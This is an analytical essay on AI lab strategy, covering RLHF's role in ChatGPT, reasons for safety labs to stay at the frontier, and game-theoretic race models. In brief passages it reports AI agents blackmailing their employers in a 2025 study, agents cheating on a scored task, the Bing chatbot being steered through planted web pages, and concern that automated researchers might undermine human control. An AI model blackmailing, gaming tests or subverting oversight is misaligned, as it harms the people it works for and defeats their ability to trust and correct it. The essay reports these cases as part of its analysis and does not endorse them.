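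Habryka doubted that rivals would have done the same. He wrote that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without any capabilities-focused lab building its own RLHF system. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff came from OpenAI. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. Christiano replied that John Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, led the team behind ChatGPT and would have done this or something equally good. Habryka was not persuaded, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have listened to an argument against it.

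Habryka overstated the technical difference. As Christiano pointed out, the underlying model had improved a good deal since GPT-3. But the claim that imitating demonstrations worked nearly as well as RLHF also looks too strong. In the InstructGPT study, labelers preferred the RLHF model to one trained only on demonstrations about 73 per cent of the time. Some of that advantage may come from extra data, because the RLHF model had also learned from tens of thousands of rankings.

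The commenters also compared two models that OpenAI offered to developers in 2022. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate outputs that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. One commenter had found 002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. Another, who used the models most days, thought the big improvement had come earlier, between the original GPT-3 and 002. None of this was a controlled test, and OpenAI may have improved 003 in other ways. 002 had also learned from human ratings, so the comparison can at most show what the reinforcement learning step added.

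### The estimates

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT added about $10 billion to investment in AI. He guessed that total investment in 2023 would be $200-500 billion, including internal spending by companies like Google, and that it could vary by about half depending on the year. If successful products accounted for half of that variation, or $50-125 billion, ChatGPT would need to account for 8 to 20 per cent of the products' effect to have added $10 billion.

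Christiano at first found this unreasonable, because if every important event received that much credit, the total would far exceed the variation to be explained. He later corrected himself. When many independent causes push investment up or down, the squares of their effects add up. A hundred causes worth $10 billion each would typically move investment by only $100 billion, since the square root of 100 × 10² is 100. So a $10 billion effect is not especially surprising.

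$10 billion is an increase of 2 to 5 per cent on the guessed total, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. But the total is doubtful. Another commenter calculated that if four big companies invested $50 billion each, each could hire about 55,000 new people, when each employed only 100,000 to 200,000. This commenter thought $50 billion was a better estimate for all the major companies together, and $10 billion would be 20 per cent of that.

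Christiano guessed that 2 to 5 per cent more investment would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. If progress were proportional to spending, the one-year increase would bring it forward by one to two and a half weeks, so his lower figure is consistent with diminishing returns. He guessed that the release of ChatGPT as a whole brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen.

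| Assumption | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceability | The public would have caught on anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out | Other labs showed little sign of building the same thing |
| Where the money goes | No special adjustment | It speeds up advanced AI perhaps 3 to 5 times as much as other AI investment |
| New entrants | Possibly more important than the timing, but he gave no figure | A small chance of a very large effect on racing |
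| Earlier arrival of advanced AI | 1-4 weeks | 8-16 weeks |

The assumption about where the money goes explains most of the difference between the two estimates. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks, which overlaps with Habryka's range. Habryka's worry about a race accounts for the rest. Neither man tried to settle the wider question of whether a new competitor in a technology race makes the others less careful.

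Both figures could be smaller once we account for what other companies would have done. If one of them would have released a similar product a year later, ChatGPT only brought the $10 billion of investment forward by a year. Christiano's example is GPT-4, which came out within four months of ChatGPT. But GPT-4 was also an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, so we can't infer from it what rivals would have done without the method.

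These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF accounts for only part of its effect. Habryka put that part at half or more, which would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano's view implies a share close to zero. All these numbers are guesses that Habryka and Christiano made within months of the release, and no one has measured the actual effects. The estimates also leave out possible benefits. Christiano thought an earlier public awakening to AI might be a good thing, and one commenter expected it to increase support for regulation.

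### Bing's "Sydney"

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its Bing search engine. The bot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, soon became notorious for hostile replies. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, using the next best method. Habryka argued that, if Gwern was right, Sydney was new evidence that RLHF made the difference between a product that could succeed commercially and one that couldn't.

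Other participants had simpler explanations. One thought Microsoft had trained the model badly, since Sydney repeated itself in a way that older models without RLHF did not. Sydney could also search the web, so users could steer it by planting pages for it to find. Habryka accepted that poor training data might be to blame, but he was sceptical and suggested a bet. He predicted that if Microsoft tried to fix the bot with more supervised training and no RLHF, it would still fail far worse than ChatGPT.

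The evidence is weak because it depends on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained the model. Even if the guess was right, it would only partly support Habryka. It would suggest that RLHF made chatbots much better behaved, but also that Microsoft was willing to release one without it, so there might still have been a race without RLHF, with worse products. However, Microsoft may have hurried only because ChatGPT had shown how much demand there was.

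### How far the case applies to later spillovers

RLHF is an unusual spillover because OpenAI published the method as well as using it. The basic method appeared in 2017, some of the code in 2019 and a detailed description of the training process in 2022. A rival who wanted to copy ChatGPT did not have to work out how OpenAI had trained it. We therefore can't infer from this case how much damage the same discovery would have done if OpenAI had used it in products but kept the method secret.

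ChatGPT also came out at an unusual time, when the public had no idea what language models could do and large companies had not yet fully committed to them. A spillover in 2026 reaches developers who are already spending heavily, so it is less likely to bring in a new competitor the size of Google. Rivals with automated researchers are also more likely to make the same discovery independently. Both differences suggest that a typical discovery would have a smaller effect today.

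On the other hand, people remember RLHF because it became so important, and they rarely debate safety methods that made no money. The average capability gain from safety research probably matters far less than RLHF did. A lab may still have to worry about the exceptions, because a few discoveries could do most of the harm and the lab may not recognize them in time. Habryka recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that Christiano had once thought RLHF was unlikely to have so large an effect, because more capabilities researchers would already have been working on it if it were a commercial bottleneck. Any lab could make the same mistake about a method its competitors are ignoring.

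Christiano thought the strongest argument that people like him had done harm was that safety-motivated researchers had helped to train language models at all. Safety research and language model training overlapped. Tom Brown, for example, co-wrote the 2017 and 2019 papers on human feedback and was first author of the paper that introduced GPT-3. Christiano's "wild" guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent over that period, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. If he is right about where the harm came from, a lab that shelves a discovery like RLHF but keeps training frontier models avoids only the smaller part of the harm.

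## Why might a safety-focused lab need to be at the frontier?

If training frontier models does more harm than any single discovery, a careful lab needs a good reason to train them at all. The case for using capability gains from safety research depends on that reason, because the gains are valuable to such a lab mainly as a way to stay at the frontier. Defenders of the strategy usually offer several reasons together. Most are reasons to have a strong model or paying customers, and only one is clearly a reason to be ahead of everyone else.

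Much of the published case comes from people with ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described the benefits of a "successful, careful AI lab" in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023). He disclosed that his wife is Anthropic's president, and he joined the company in 2025. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked for Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 and explained why in a post. These ties are a reason to treat their arguments with caution, though both concede more to the critics than one might expect.

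### Access to the strongest models

Anthropic gave four reasons in 2023 for doing safety research on frontier systems:

- The most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods, such as Constitutional AI and debate, work only on large models.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

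All four reasons concern how capable a model is, not how it ranks against other models. A model that was at the frontier three years ago is just as capable today, and researchers can now download similar ones. So these reasons require a lab to keep up only if the important problems appear in the newest models and can't wait until such models are common. That may well be the case, since a lab that discovers a problem a year after its rivals have deployed models with that problem is too late to prevent the first accidents.

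In 2026, one researcher tested how often safety research has needed frontier models. The sample was 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from three annual reviews of technical AI safety. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how far each one's central result depended on frontier capabilities. It could not classify 44 of them, which left 477.

| Score | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
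| 1 | The result needed no experiments on AI models (a mathematical proof, for example) | 12.4% |
| 2 | Smaller, older or specialized models were enough | 52.0% |
| 3 | Stronger models helped, but the central result also held on weaker ones | 32.9% |
| 4 | The result required frontier capabilities or access | 2.7% |

The share of papers scoring 4 fell from 6.5 per cent in 2023 to 1.9 per cent in 2025. Only 13 papers in the whole collection scored 4, including five of the 268 from 2025, so classifying a few papers differently could erase this trend. The finding that the share stayed small while models improved greatly is more reliable.

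The need for frontier models varied a good deal by field. All 43 theory papers scored 1 or 2, and so did 86.5 per cent of papers on interpretability, the field that most needs access to a model's internals. Most interpretability researchers could evidently use models well short of the frontier. Control and monitoring, which studies how to supervise a model that may be trying to evade its supervisors, had the highest share of 4s, at 8.9 per cent. A model too weak to evade its supervisors is a poor test of these methods. Yet Redwood Research, which doesn't build frontier models, pioneered this field.

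Anthropic's claim has more support among influential papers. In the top quarter by citations per year, 7.3 per cent scored 4 and 47.9 per cent scored 3. These papers also tended to test open and closed models together, which an outsider can often do by paying for access to the closed ones.

The scoring has obvious weaknesses. The language model's scores matched the researcher's on only five of the ten papers the researcher scored by hand, although the other five differed by just one level and none of those involved a 4. Rescoring 100 papers with instructions that favoured frontier dependence raised the share of 4s to only 5 per cent. So 4s stayed rare when the wording changed, but nobody has measured how reliably the language model identifies them.

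The sample is a bigger problem, because researchers choose questions they can answer with the models they have. An academic without access to a frontier model's internals will write about something else, so the sample can't include the paper she would have written with access. It also leaves out unpublished work inside the labs, where research on the newest models is most likely to be. And counting papers gives a minor result the same weight as the discovery of a dangerous new behaviour.

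A "weaker" model may be only slightly weaker than those at the frontier. A 2025 study of whether AI agents would turn against their employers scored 3 because the behaviour also appeared in models that the classifier placed below the frontier. One of these, DeepSeek-R1, resorted to blackmail in 79 per cent of trials in the main scenario, but it was only a few months old at the time. This suggests that a lab slightly behind the frontier could have done the work, but it doesn't show whether a lab five years behind could have.

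Some of the scores of 4 are doubtful too. OpenAI's work on deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers, scored 4 because the paper showed its result only on o1, then a frontier model. The method might also have worked on a weaker model.

The evidence supports staying fairly close to the frontier for some kinds of research, but not Anthropic's broader statement that safety research has to happen there.

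### Money and staff

Karnofsky argued that a moderately competitive lab that is much more concerned about alignment than its peers could make a lot of money and spend it on alignment and developing safety standards. Large experiments need computing power that few charities or universities can afford. Safety research that also makes a product better or cheaper to train adds directly to the money available for this work.

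He thought such a lab could earn large profits while doing little to speed up AI, by never releasing anything more advanced than others already had. A lab that followed this rule would use a spillover to catch up with its best rival, but would not sell the improvement if it had already caught up. The situation had changed by July 2025, when Karnofsky told Rob Wiblin, in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that many people thought Anthropic had the best models in the world.

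A frontier lab, however, has to spend much of what it earns on its next model, or it will soon stop earning. Suppose a capability gain from safety research brings in $100 million and the lab spends a tenth of it on more safety research. The other $90 million pays for computing, sales and more capable models. The value of the $10 million depends on how the rest of the money affects the AI race. Karnofsky's essay gives no figure for the share that safety should receive, and without one it is hard to tell whether a lab sells products to fund safety or funds safety because it can afford to.

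Even a lab with plenty of money can only hire the people who are available. Carlsmith took seriously the complaint that Anthropic was already absorbing too much of the AI safety community's talent. Concentrating researchers at one company could make them think alike, discourage them from criticising it and leave the field too dependent on it. He saw some benefit in having many like-minded colleagues, and decided to join anyway. When a rich lab hires an established safety researcher from a non-profit, the world gains only the difference between what she achieves in the two jobs. The case for hiring is stronger with engineers who would otherwise have worked on something unrelated to safety.

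Karnofsky himself pointed out that, until AI systems are dangerous enough to threaten human survival, a lab's leaders can almost always say they must move fast and raise money now to do good later. This is the most worrying feature of the argument, because leaders can't use it to decide when to stop.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's supporters hope for a "race to the top", in which a company gains from being seen as responsible and its competitors have to match it. For example, a lab with a good reputation for safety might attract better researchers, and rivals might then improve their own practices to keep their researchers. Karnofsky distinguishes this from a simpler process, in which a lab finds a safety measure that places little burden on it and other companies adopt the measure because they have no strong reason not to. He argues that companies would much rather copy something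 that already works elsewhere than experiment themselves.

Karnofsky's model is the campaign for cage-free eggs, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund. Advocates asked grocers and fast-food chains for pledges, and once some companies had agreed, others quickly followed. He put adherence at about 50 per cent, maybe more. He told Wiblin that this approach works only when a measure is cheap for the company and still does some good.

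Published safety policies are the best candidate for a similar success in AI. In March 2023, Anthropic announced that it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if they met safety standards. When 80,000 Hours interviewed an Anthropic researcher in 2024, it reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had all released policies with a lot in common. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) also found that the three policies had similar basic structures. Each company defines levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and monitors its models for them.

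It is harder to say how much of this Anthropic caused. The three companies hire from the same pool of researchers, many of whom already worried about the same risks. The companies also faced the same outside pressure. According to *Lab Safety Culture*, a page on an unsigned wiki, 20 companies signed safety commitments in Seoul. OpenAI and DeepMind might have written much the same policies without Anthropic, perhaps a little later.

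Training methods may be another case of one lab's safety practice influencing others. OpenAI's rule-based AI grader resembles Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which came out two years earlier. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want a substitute for human ratings, and a safety practice that saves money will spread whether or not its inventor sets a good example.

Other companies have not followed. According to the same wiki page, xAI was releasing models without safety reports, and the gap between the top three companies and others such as xAI, Meta and DeepSeek was widening. This is a weak source and may be out of date. But if it is right about xAI, low cost is not enough to make a practice spread, because a safety report costs very little compared with training a model. Some companies may not care about being seen as responsible, perhaps because their customers and recruits don't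 care either.

None of these cases involves a very expensive practice, such as delaying a strong model for six months while competitors sell theirs. Pledges on eggs spread because they cost little, and a safety policy also costs little until a model reaches one of its thresholds. So the evidence for a race to the top is moderate for cheap measures and very limited for those that would slow a company down.

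To set norms, a lab needs commercial success more than technical leadership. Rivals have little reason to imitate a careful company that is failing, but a lab with the second- or third-best model and a successful business can show them that precautions are affordable. Karnofsky said that having "the most powerful and/or most popular models" helps a lab set norms, though popularity alone would probably be enough.

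### A hearing from governments

A leading developer can also give governments information that nobody else has, because it sees how people use its models and how the models behave in tests. It can publish what it learns whatever its competitors do. Karnofsky thinks officials prefer to copy arrangements that already work and to hire the people who run them, so a voluntary standard at a few companies may later become law. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that, if alignment proved unsolvable, its role would be to gather the evidence and warn others. Such a warning would be hard to dismiss because it would go against the company's commercial interest.

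There is some sign that officials and their advisers listen to frontier labs. Frazier (2026), who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, wrote in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* that the policy views of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, carry significant weight. Frazier advised policymakers to consider those views with healthy scepticism because Amodei has so much at stake financially.

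The same article shows how little control a lab has over what its listeners conclude. Amodei's long essay on the dangers of AI also urged governments to intervene "as surgically as possible" and to impose no more burden than necessary. Frazier used it to argue for laws that expire unless legislators renew them, and for allowing most uses of AI without prior permission, with intervention only against proven risks at the frontier. These proposals may be good policy, but they don't convey alarm about the dangers of AI.

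A critic who debated the *Playbook* with Karnofsky argued that a lab will oppose any rule that would seriously slow its own progress, and that its influence will make such rules less likely. The critic's reason was that a lab has to attract investors and staff, which is difficult if it says too loudly that everyone should slow down. Karnofsky replied that a rule binding every company need not hurt any one of them, and that major firms in other industries have supported regulation that slowed them down. Carlsmith, however, thought it plausible that he would have pushed harder for regulation than Anthropic had, though he did not know the details of its lobbying.

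People outside labs can also have influence. Karnofsky acknowledged that non-profits can offer a neutrality that companies lack. A government deciding whether to believe a warning would probably want the company's data and an outsider's judgement of what the data mean.

### Would someone less careful take the place?

Anthropic calls its strategy a "calculated bet" in a passage that Frazier quotes. The company believes that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety.

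Karnofsky defended this view to Wiblin. He said Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. Too many AI developers don't believe in the risks or don't care about them, he argued, so his own restraint would have almost no bearing on theirs. He therefore rejected the comparison with littering, where everyone would be better off if people like you behaved better. Even if everyone who shared his concerns stayed away from AI companies, he would expect progress to slow only slightly.

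This concedes that rivals would not completely fill the gap. Some capable people would stop working on capabilities, and Karnofsky said that, other things being equal, he would welcome the delay. He claims that the world would lose more from the absence of careful people than it would gain from the delay. He may be right, but nobody has measured either quantity, and one of them is how much a careful lab speeds up or provokes its rivals.

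Carlsmith put the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and wrote that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing or playing an important role in such a catastrophe. He did not think the benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, justified anyone building it with present knowledge, and he saw only one viable justification, that someone else would build it anyway. He still judged Anthropic to be good for the world in expectation, because it can do useful things that only a frontier company can do, but he was less sure of this than he would have liked.

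If a lab's only justification for being at the frontier is what others are doing, it loses that justification when the others are willing to stop. Carlsmith therefore wants Anthropic to be ready to join a collective effort to hold back. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should leave the race even if others continue, and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that it would do so despite commercial pressure.

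In a later essay on restraint, Carlsmith used a simple model to show that developers need not be trapped in a race. Two countries could each build superintelligence. If yours builds it first, the risk of extinction is 50 per cent. If your rival does, the risk is 60 per cent, and if neither rushes it is 10 per cent. To see what follows, give survival in a world that your country leads a value of 1, survival in a world your rival leads a value of *v* (between 0 and 1), and survival after both have held back a value halfway between. If your rival holds back, your choices are worth:

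- rushing: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- holding back: 0.9 × (1 + *v*) / 2

Holding back is better whenever *v*, the value you place on a world led by your rival, is more than one-ninth, so rushing makes sense only if you regard that world as almost worthless. But if your rival rushes, holding back is worth only 0.4*v*, which is always less than 0.5, so you would want a chance of getting there first. Both sides may therefore rush because each expects the other to. A lab that keeps announcing that powerful AI is inevitable could strengthen that expectation and so help make powerful AI inevitable.

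Carlsmith recognized that the model fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger, because that side will rush whatever the other does. Karnofsky thinks the real industry is full of people who don't believe in it. Their disagreement with the critics is partly about what particular rivals believe, and the answer could change as evidence of danger accumulates.

Even if a careful lab ought to stay at the frontier, leaving one minor capability gain unused would hardly make it fall behind. The argument for staying at the frontier applies to a discovery large enough to decide whether the lab can compete, or to a policy of shelving so many small ones that the lab gradually falls behind. It also doesn't show which labs are careful. Every developer, including those Karnofsky is worried about, can believe that the others are worse.

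### Automating safety research when it matters

The last argument most clearly favours being ahead. Karnofsky imagines a careful lab that is several months ahead when AI systems become roughly as capable as people. It could assign huge numbers of these systems to alignment research. If that failed, the systems could produce strong demonstrations of the danger. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* reports his view that even a few months could yield "millions of person-years" of work.

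Each agent in the April 2026 experiment cost $22 an hour. At that rate, a million person-years of 2,000 hours each would cost $44 billion, and finishing in 90 days would take about 930,000 agents running day and night. Future agents may be much cheaper, or do more in an hour than a person does. But the lab would still need enough computers, and would most likely have to divert them from serving customers and training its next model. This links the argument to the one about revenue, because a lab without money could not run the programme, however good its model was.

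The lab also needs time. In Karnofsky's plan, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead," a developer that is ahead slows down to work on safety, but not for so long that it falls behind. A three-month lead gives it at most three months for this work, and possibly less if everyone is racing, including the careful lab that is trying to build up its lead. Adding more AI agents can't make up for all the missing time, because some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones. Carlsmith considers automated alignment research very important because human researchers are scarce and slow, but he stresses that AI researchers will need time too.

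Someone also has to check the work. Explaining his doubts about Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that humans would be relying on systems they had little experience with, and would find it increasingly hard to evaluate the results. Some of those systems might be actively working to undermine human control. The April agents found ways to cheat on a task with a numerical score, and much of alignment research has no such score. A million person-years of work that nobody can check might make a lab more confident without making it any safer.

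The best model for safety research also may not have to be the most capable one. A lab slightly behind the frontier could perhaps automate a good deal of safety research, much as Claude Sonnet 5 found safety training data for the stronger Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 could do this only because Anthropic owned both models. A lab that is behind can publish its methods, but it can't make its rivals apply them to stronger systems.

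Finally, the lab has to carry out the plan. After years of rewarding people for staying ahead, it must recognize the right moment and move its best staff and most of its computers to work that earns no money. The lead is valuable for safety only if the lab can recognize that moment, and a reader of Karnofsky's proposal asked whether a lab would know when to pause.

### Near the frontier or ahead of it?

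The arguments would justify quite different amounts of effort to keep up:

| Reason to be there | What the lab needs | Does it need to lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Research access | Models strong enough to show the problem, before it does harm | Usually not; close behind is enough for most known research |
| Revenue | A product that customers will pay for | No, unless buyers mostly choose the single best model |
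| Setting norms | Visible commercial success | No |
| Advising governments | Standing as a serious developer, and evidence of its own | No, though leading may win it more attention |
| Keeping out someone worse | A place that a less careful developer would otherwise take | No |
| Automated safety research | Capable agents, a lot of computing and time to use them | Yes, if it plans to slow down without falling behind |

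A lab that has fallen well behind can therefore cite nearly all of these reasons for using capability gains from its safety research. A lab level with its rivals has a weaker case because it already has most of what it needs, though it may have to keep using such gains to stay level. A lab that is already ahead has to rely mainly on the plan to automate safety research, and that plan works only if the lab eventually stops extending its lead and uses the time it has gained for safety research.

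Such a lab could also use the capability gain only for internal safety work. This would put less pressure on its rivals, but the lab would lose some of the revenue that pays for its research.

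## Does a careful competitor make the race more dangerous?

When a lab uses a capability gain to stay near the frontier, its rivals have to do more to beat it. If they respond by working faster or testing less, the gain may do more harm than good. In the oldest mathematical model of such a race, a gain makes disaster less likely when the leader uses it and more likely when a team that is behind uses it to catch up. This is a problem for a safety-focused lab, because a lab has the most reasons to use a gain when it is behind. There is little evidence from the real industry. Companies clearly watch each other, but it is hard to show that one company's release made another move faster.

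### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

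A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins. Its safety depends on enmity and on its lead over the second team, Δ:

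s = Δ / e (or 1, if Δ is larger than e)

To see why, suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is also its chance of a safe win. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently *s* > Δ/*e*. So the leader takes as much care as it can without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

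If two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and one leads by 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4. The laggard would have to cut its own safety below 0.2 to win. It gains nothing by doing so, because a 20 per cent chance of winning safely is worth no more to it than a 40 per cent chance of the leader winning safely, an outcome it values at 0.5. The table shows what happens when one or both teams use a capability gain of 0.1. The numbers only illustrate the formula.

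| Who uses the gain | Lead | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| The leader | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| The laggard | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |

A laggard could also overtake the leader with a large gain. In this example, it would need a gain of more than 0.4 to end up further ahead than it had been behind, and any smaller gain leaves the race at least as close as before. It makes no difference which team is in front, because Armstrong and colleagues gave all the teams the same preferences.

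The last row represents a discovery that spreads to everyone. The risk stays the same because only the difference in capability matters. But the model doesn't include timing, so it leaves out the earlier arrival of powerful AI that Christiano and Habryka tried to estimate.

More teams make matters worse. Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random from a range of 0 to *μ*. A large *μ* means that skill matters more than risk-taking. If *μ* is no larger than *e*, the average chance of disaster with *n* teams is:

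1 − μ / (e(n + 1))

When *μ* equals *e*, the figure is 67 per cent for two teams, 75 per cent for three and 83 per cent for five. With more teams, the best two are likely to be closer in capability, so Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging teams to merge.

### A lab that refuses to go below a minimum

Armstrong and colleagues did not consider a lab that keeps to a fixed minimum level of safety whatever its rivals do, but their payoffs imply what would happen to it. Suppose a careful lab never lets its safety fall below 0.5, and everything else is as in the example.

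If the careful lab is 0.2 ahead, it would have to lower its safety to 0.4 to keep its rival from overtaking. It has promised not to go that low, so the rival wins with a safety of just under 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 70 per cent. With a stricter minimum of 0.9, the rival could win with a safety of just under 0.7, and the chance of disaster would fall to about 30 per cent. A minimum between 0.4 and 0.6 increases the risk, while one above 0.6 reduces it, because a rival that faces little competition can take precautions of its own and still win.

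That result depends on the rival wanting to be careful when competition allows it. Karnofsky thinks many AI developers don't believe in the danger, and such a rival would win by a wide margin and take no more care than before. A careful lab facing a rival like that can reduce the risk only by winning.

If the careful lab is 0.2 behind, the leader knows that it won't cut its safety below 0.5. The leader can therefore be as careful as 0.7 and still win. A capability gain of 0.1 changes the two cases in opposite directions:

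| Position of the careful lab | Without the gain | With the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 ahead | Rival wins; 70% chance of disaster | Careful lab wins; 40% |
| 0.2 behind | Rival wins; 30% | Rival wins; 40% |

The top row shows the best argument for spillovers in this model. There, the careful lab's precautions would make it lose the race, and the capability gain offsets their effect. In the bottom row, the gain only puts pressure on the leader.

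Whether a careful competitor makes the race more dangerous also depends on what one compares it with. When the careful lab is behind, the chance of disaster is 30 per cent. If an ordinary lab were behind instead, the chance would be 60 per cent. If no lab were behind, it would be zero, because a developer with no competitor would choose complete safety. Anthropic's defenders tend to compare it with a less careful company in the same position, while its critics tend to compare it with having no company there.

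These conclusions depend on strong assumptions. The model has a single prize, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, and everyone agrees about the odds. Nobody learns anything about safety during the race or earns money before it ends. The model is useful for identifying which facts matter, but a real lab can't use it to estimate how much risk its next release adds.

### When safer technology leads to more risk

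*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait for better knowledge, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well.

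Making the technology safer makes each deployment less likely to go wrong, but it also makes states more willing to deploy. In one of the paper's examples, with low enmity and one state ahead, both states hold off while the most powerful version available carries a risk of more than about 20 per cent. Below about 17 per cent, both deploy it at every opportunity. A safety advance that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore raise the total risk of disaster. A further cut from 16 to 10 per cent would lower it, because both states would already be deploying at every opportunity.

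So safety research is most likely to backfire among fairly friendly rivals who would otherwise have waited. Bitter rivals may already be deploying everything they have, in which case making it safer only reduces the risk. Companies that release their strongest models as soon as they can are closer to bitter rivals in this respect. That is mildly reassuring about safety research in general, but less so about research that makes a company confident enough to release a model it had been holding back. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety finding until it reduces the risk substantially, or work on making a weaker version safer so that states choose it over the stronger one.

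*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a large gap can be more dangerous than a tie, which seems to contradict the basic model in *Racing to the Precipice*. In the basic model the highest score always wins, so a laggard has to overtake or lose. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* a laggard has some chance of winning whenever it deploys. If it is capable and hates losing, it may risk deploying a version it barely understands, and it would be more cautious if it caught up. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much hope, it waits, and the gap is safer than the tie. A careful lab can't tell whether extending its lead is safe without knowing how desperate its nearest rival is.

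This work is about states, and where several outcomes were possible, it focuses mainly on the least dangerous. It also assumes that knowledge advances at a fixed average rate, so a state can respond to a rival by deploying recklessly but not by doing research faster, which is the reaction critics of spillovers fear most.

### When would leader and laggard rather pause?

In both models, competitors decide how much risk to take to win. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) asked when two states would prefer to pause work on superintelligence altogether. They assumed that a state that raced and won would have a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the system, a figure they based on surveys of researchers. A state that pauses avoids this risk and can still win, but is less likely to.

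Each state's choice depends on *C*, the harm from losing control, measured against a safe win worth 1. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all race in which the more capable state usually wins. Its column headings include the paper's names for the four possible "worlds".

| Leader's chance of winning if both race | Both race (Preemption) | Leader pauses, laggard races (Subversion) | Both race or both pause, depending on trust (Trust) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |
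|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | *C* below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | Never | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |

A bigger lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. Suppose both states put the cost at 3. When the leader has a 73 per cent chance of winning, both will pause if each trusts the other to. If the leader uses a capability gain to raise its chance to 88 per cent, it becomes willing to pause alone, but the laggard will race whatever the leader does.

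In a New Indian Express column on using chip controls to hold China back, Aditya Sinha argued that in the Subversion world, greater fear of catastrophe makes the laggard stop racing, while having fewer chips does not. The formulas support this, since a weaker laggard has to fear catastrophe more before it will pause. But a weaker laggard is also less likely to succeed if it races, so chip controls could still reduce the danger.

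The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and some of its contributors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The preprint assumes that two states each make one decision and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs may differ, and that difference is the main problem for a careful lab facing a rival that dismisses the risk.

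*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes the opposite, that competitors race however large the shared catastrophe is. A shared catastrophe deters a competitor only if the competitor's own restraint makes the catastrophe less likely. In the preprint, restraint does this because a state that pauses may still win, and would then win safely. A lab that expects someone else to deploy anyway, and has little chance of winning after a pause, has no such reason to hold back.

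### What rivals can see

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, rather than making a single decision, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the best model gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that grows with the gap. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is high, the leader goes a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle and then pauses, while the firm behind keeps racing to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

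In this scenario, only the best model creates danger, so a rival does no direct harm by catching up. It may do indirect harm, because the leader pauses only until safety research or the rival catches up. Once the rival has caught up, both firms pause if they are only slightly ahead of safety research and race if they are far ahead of it.

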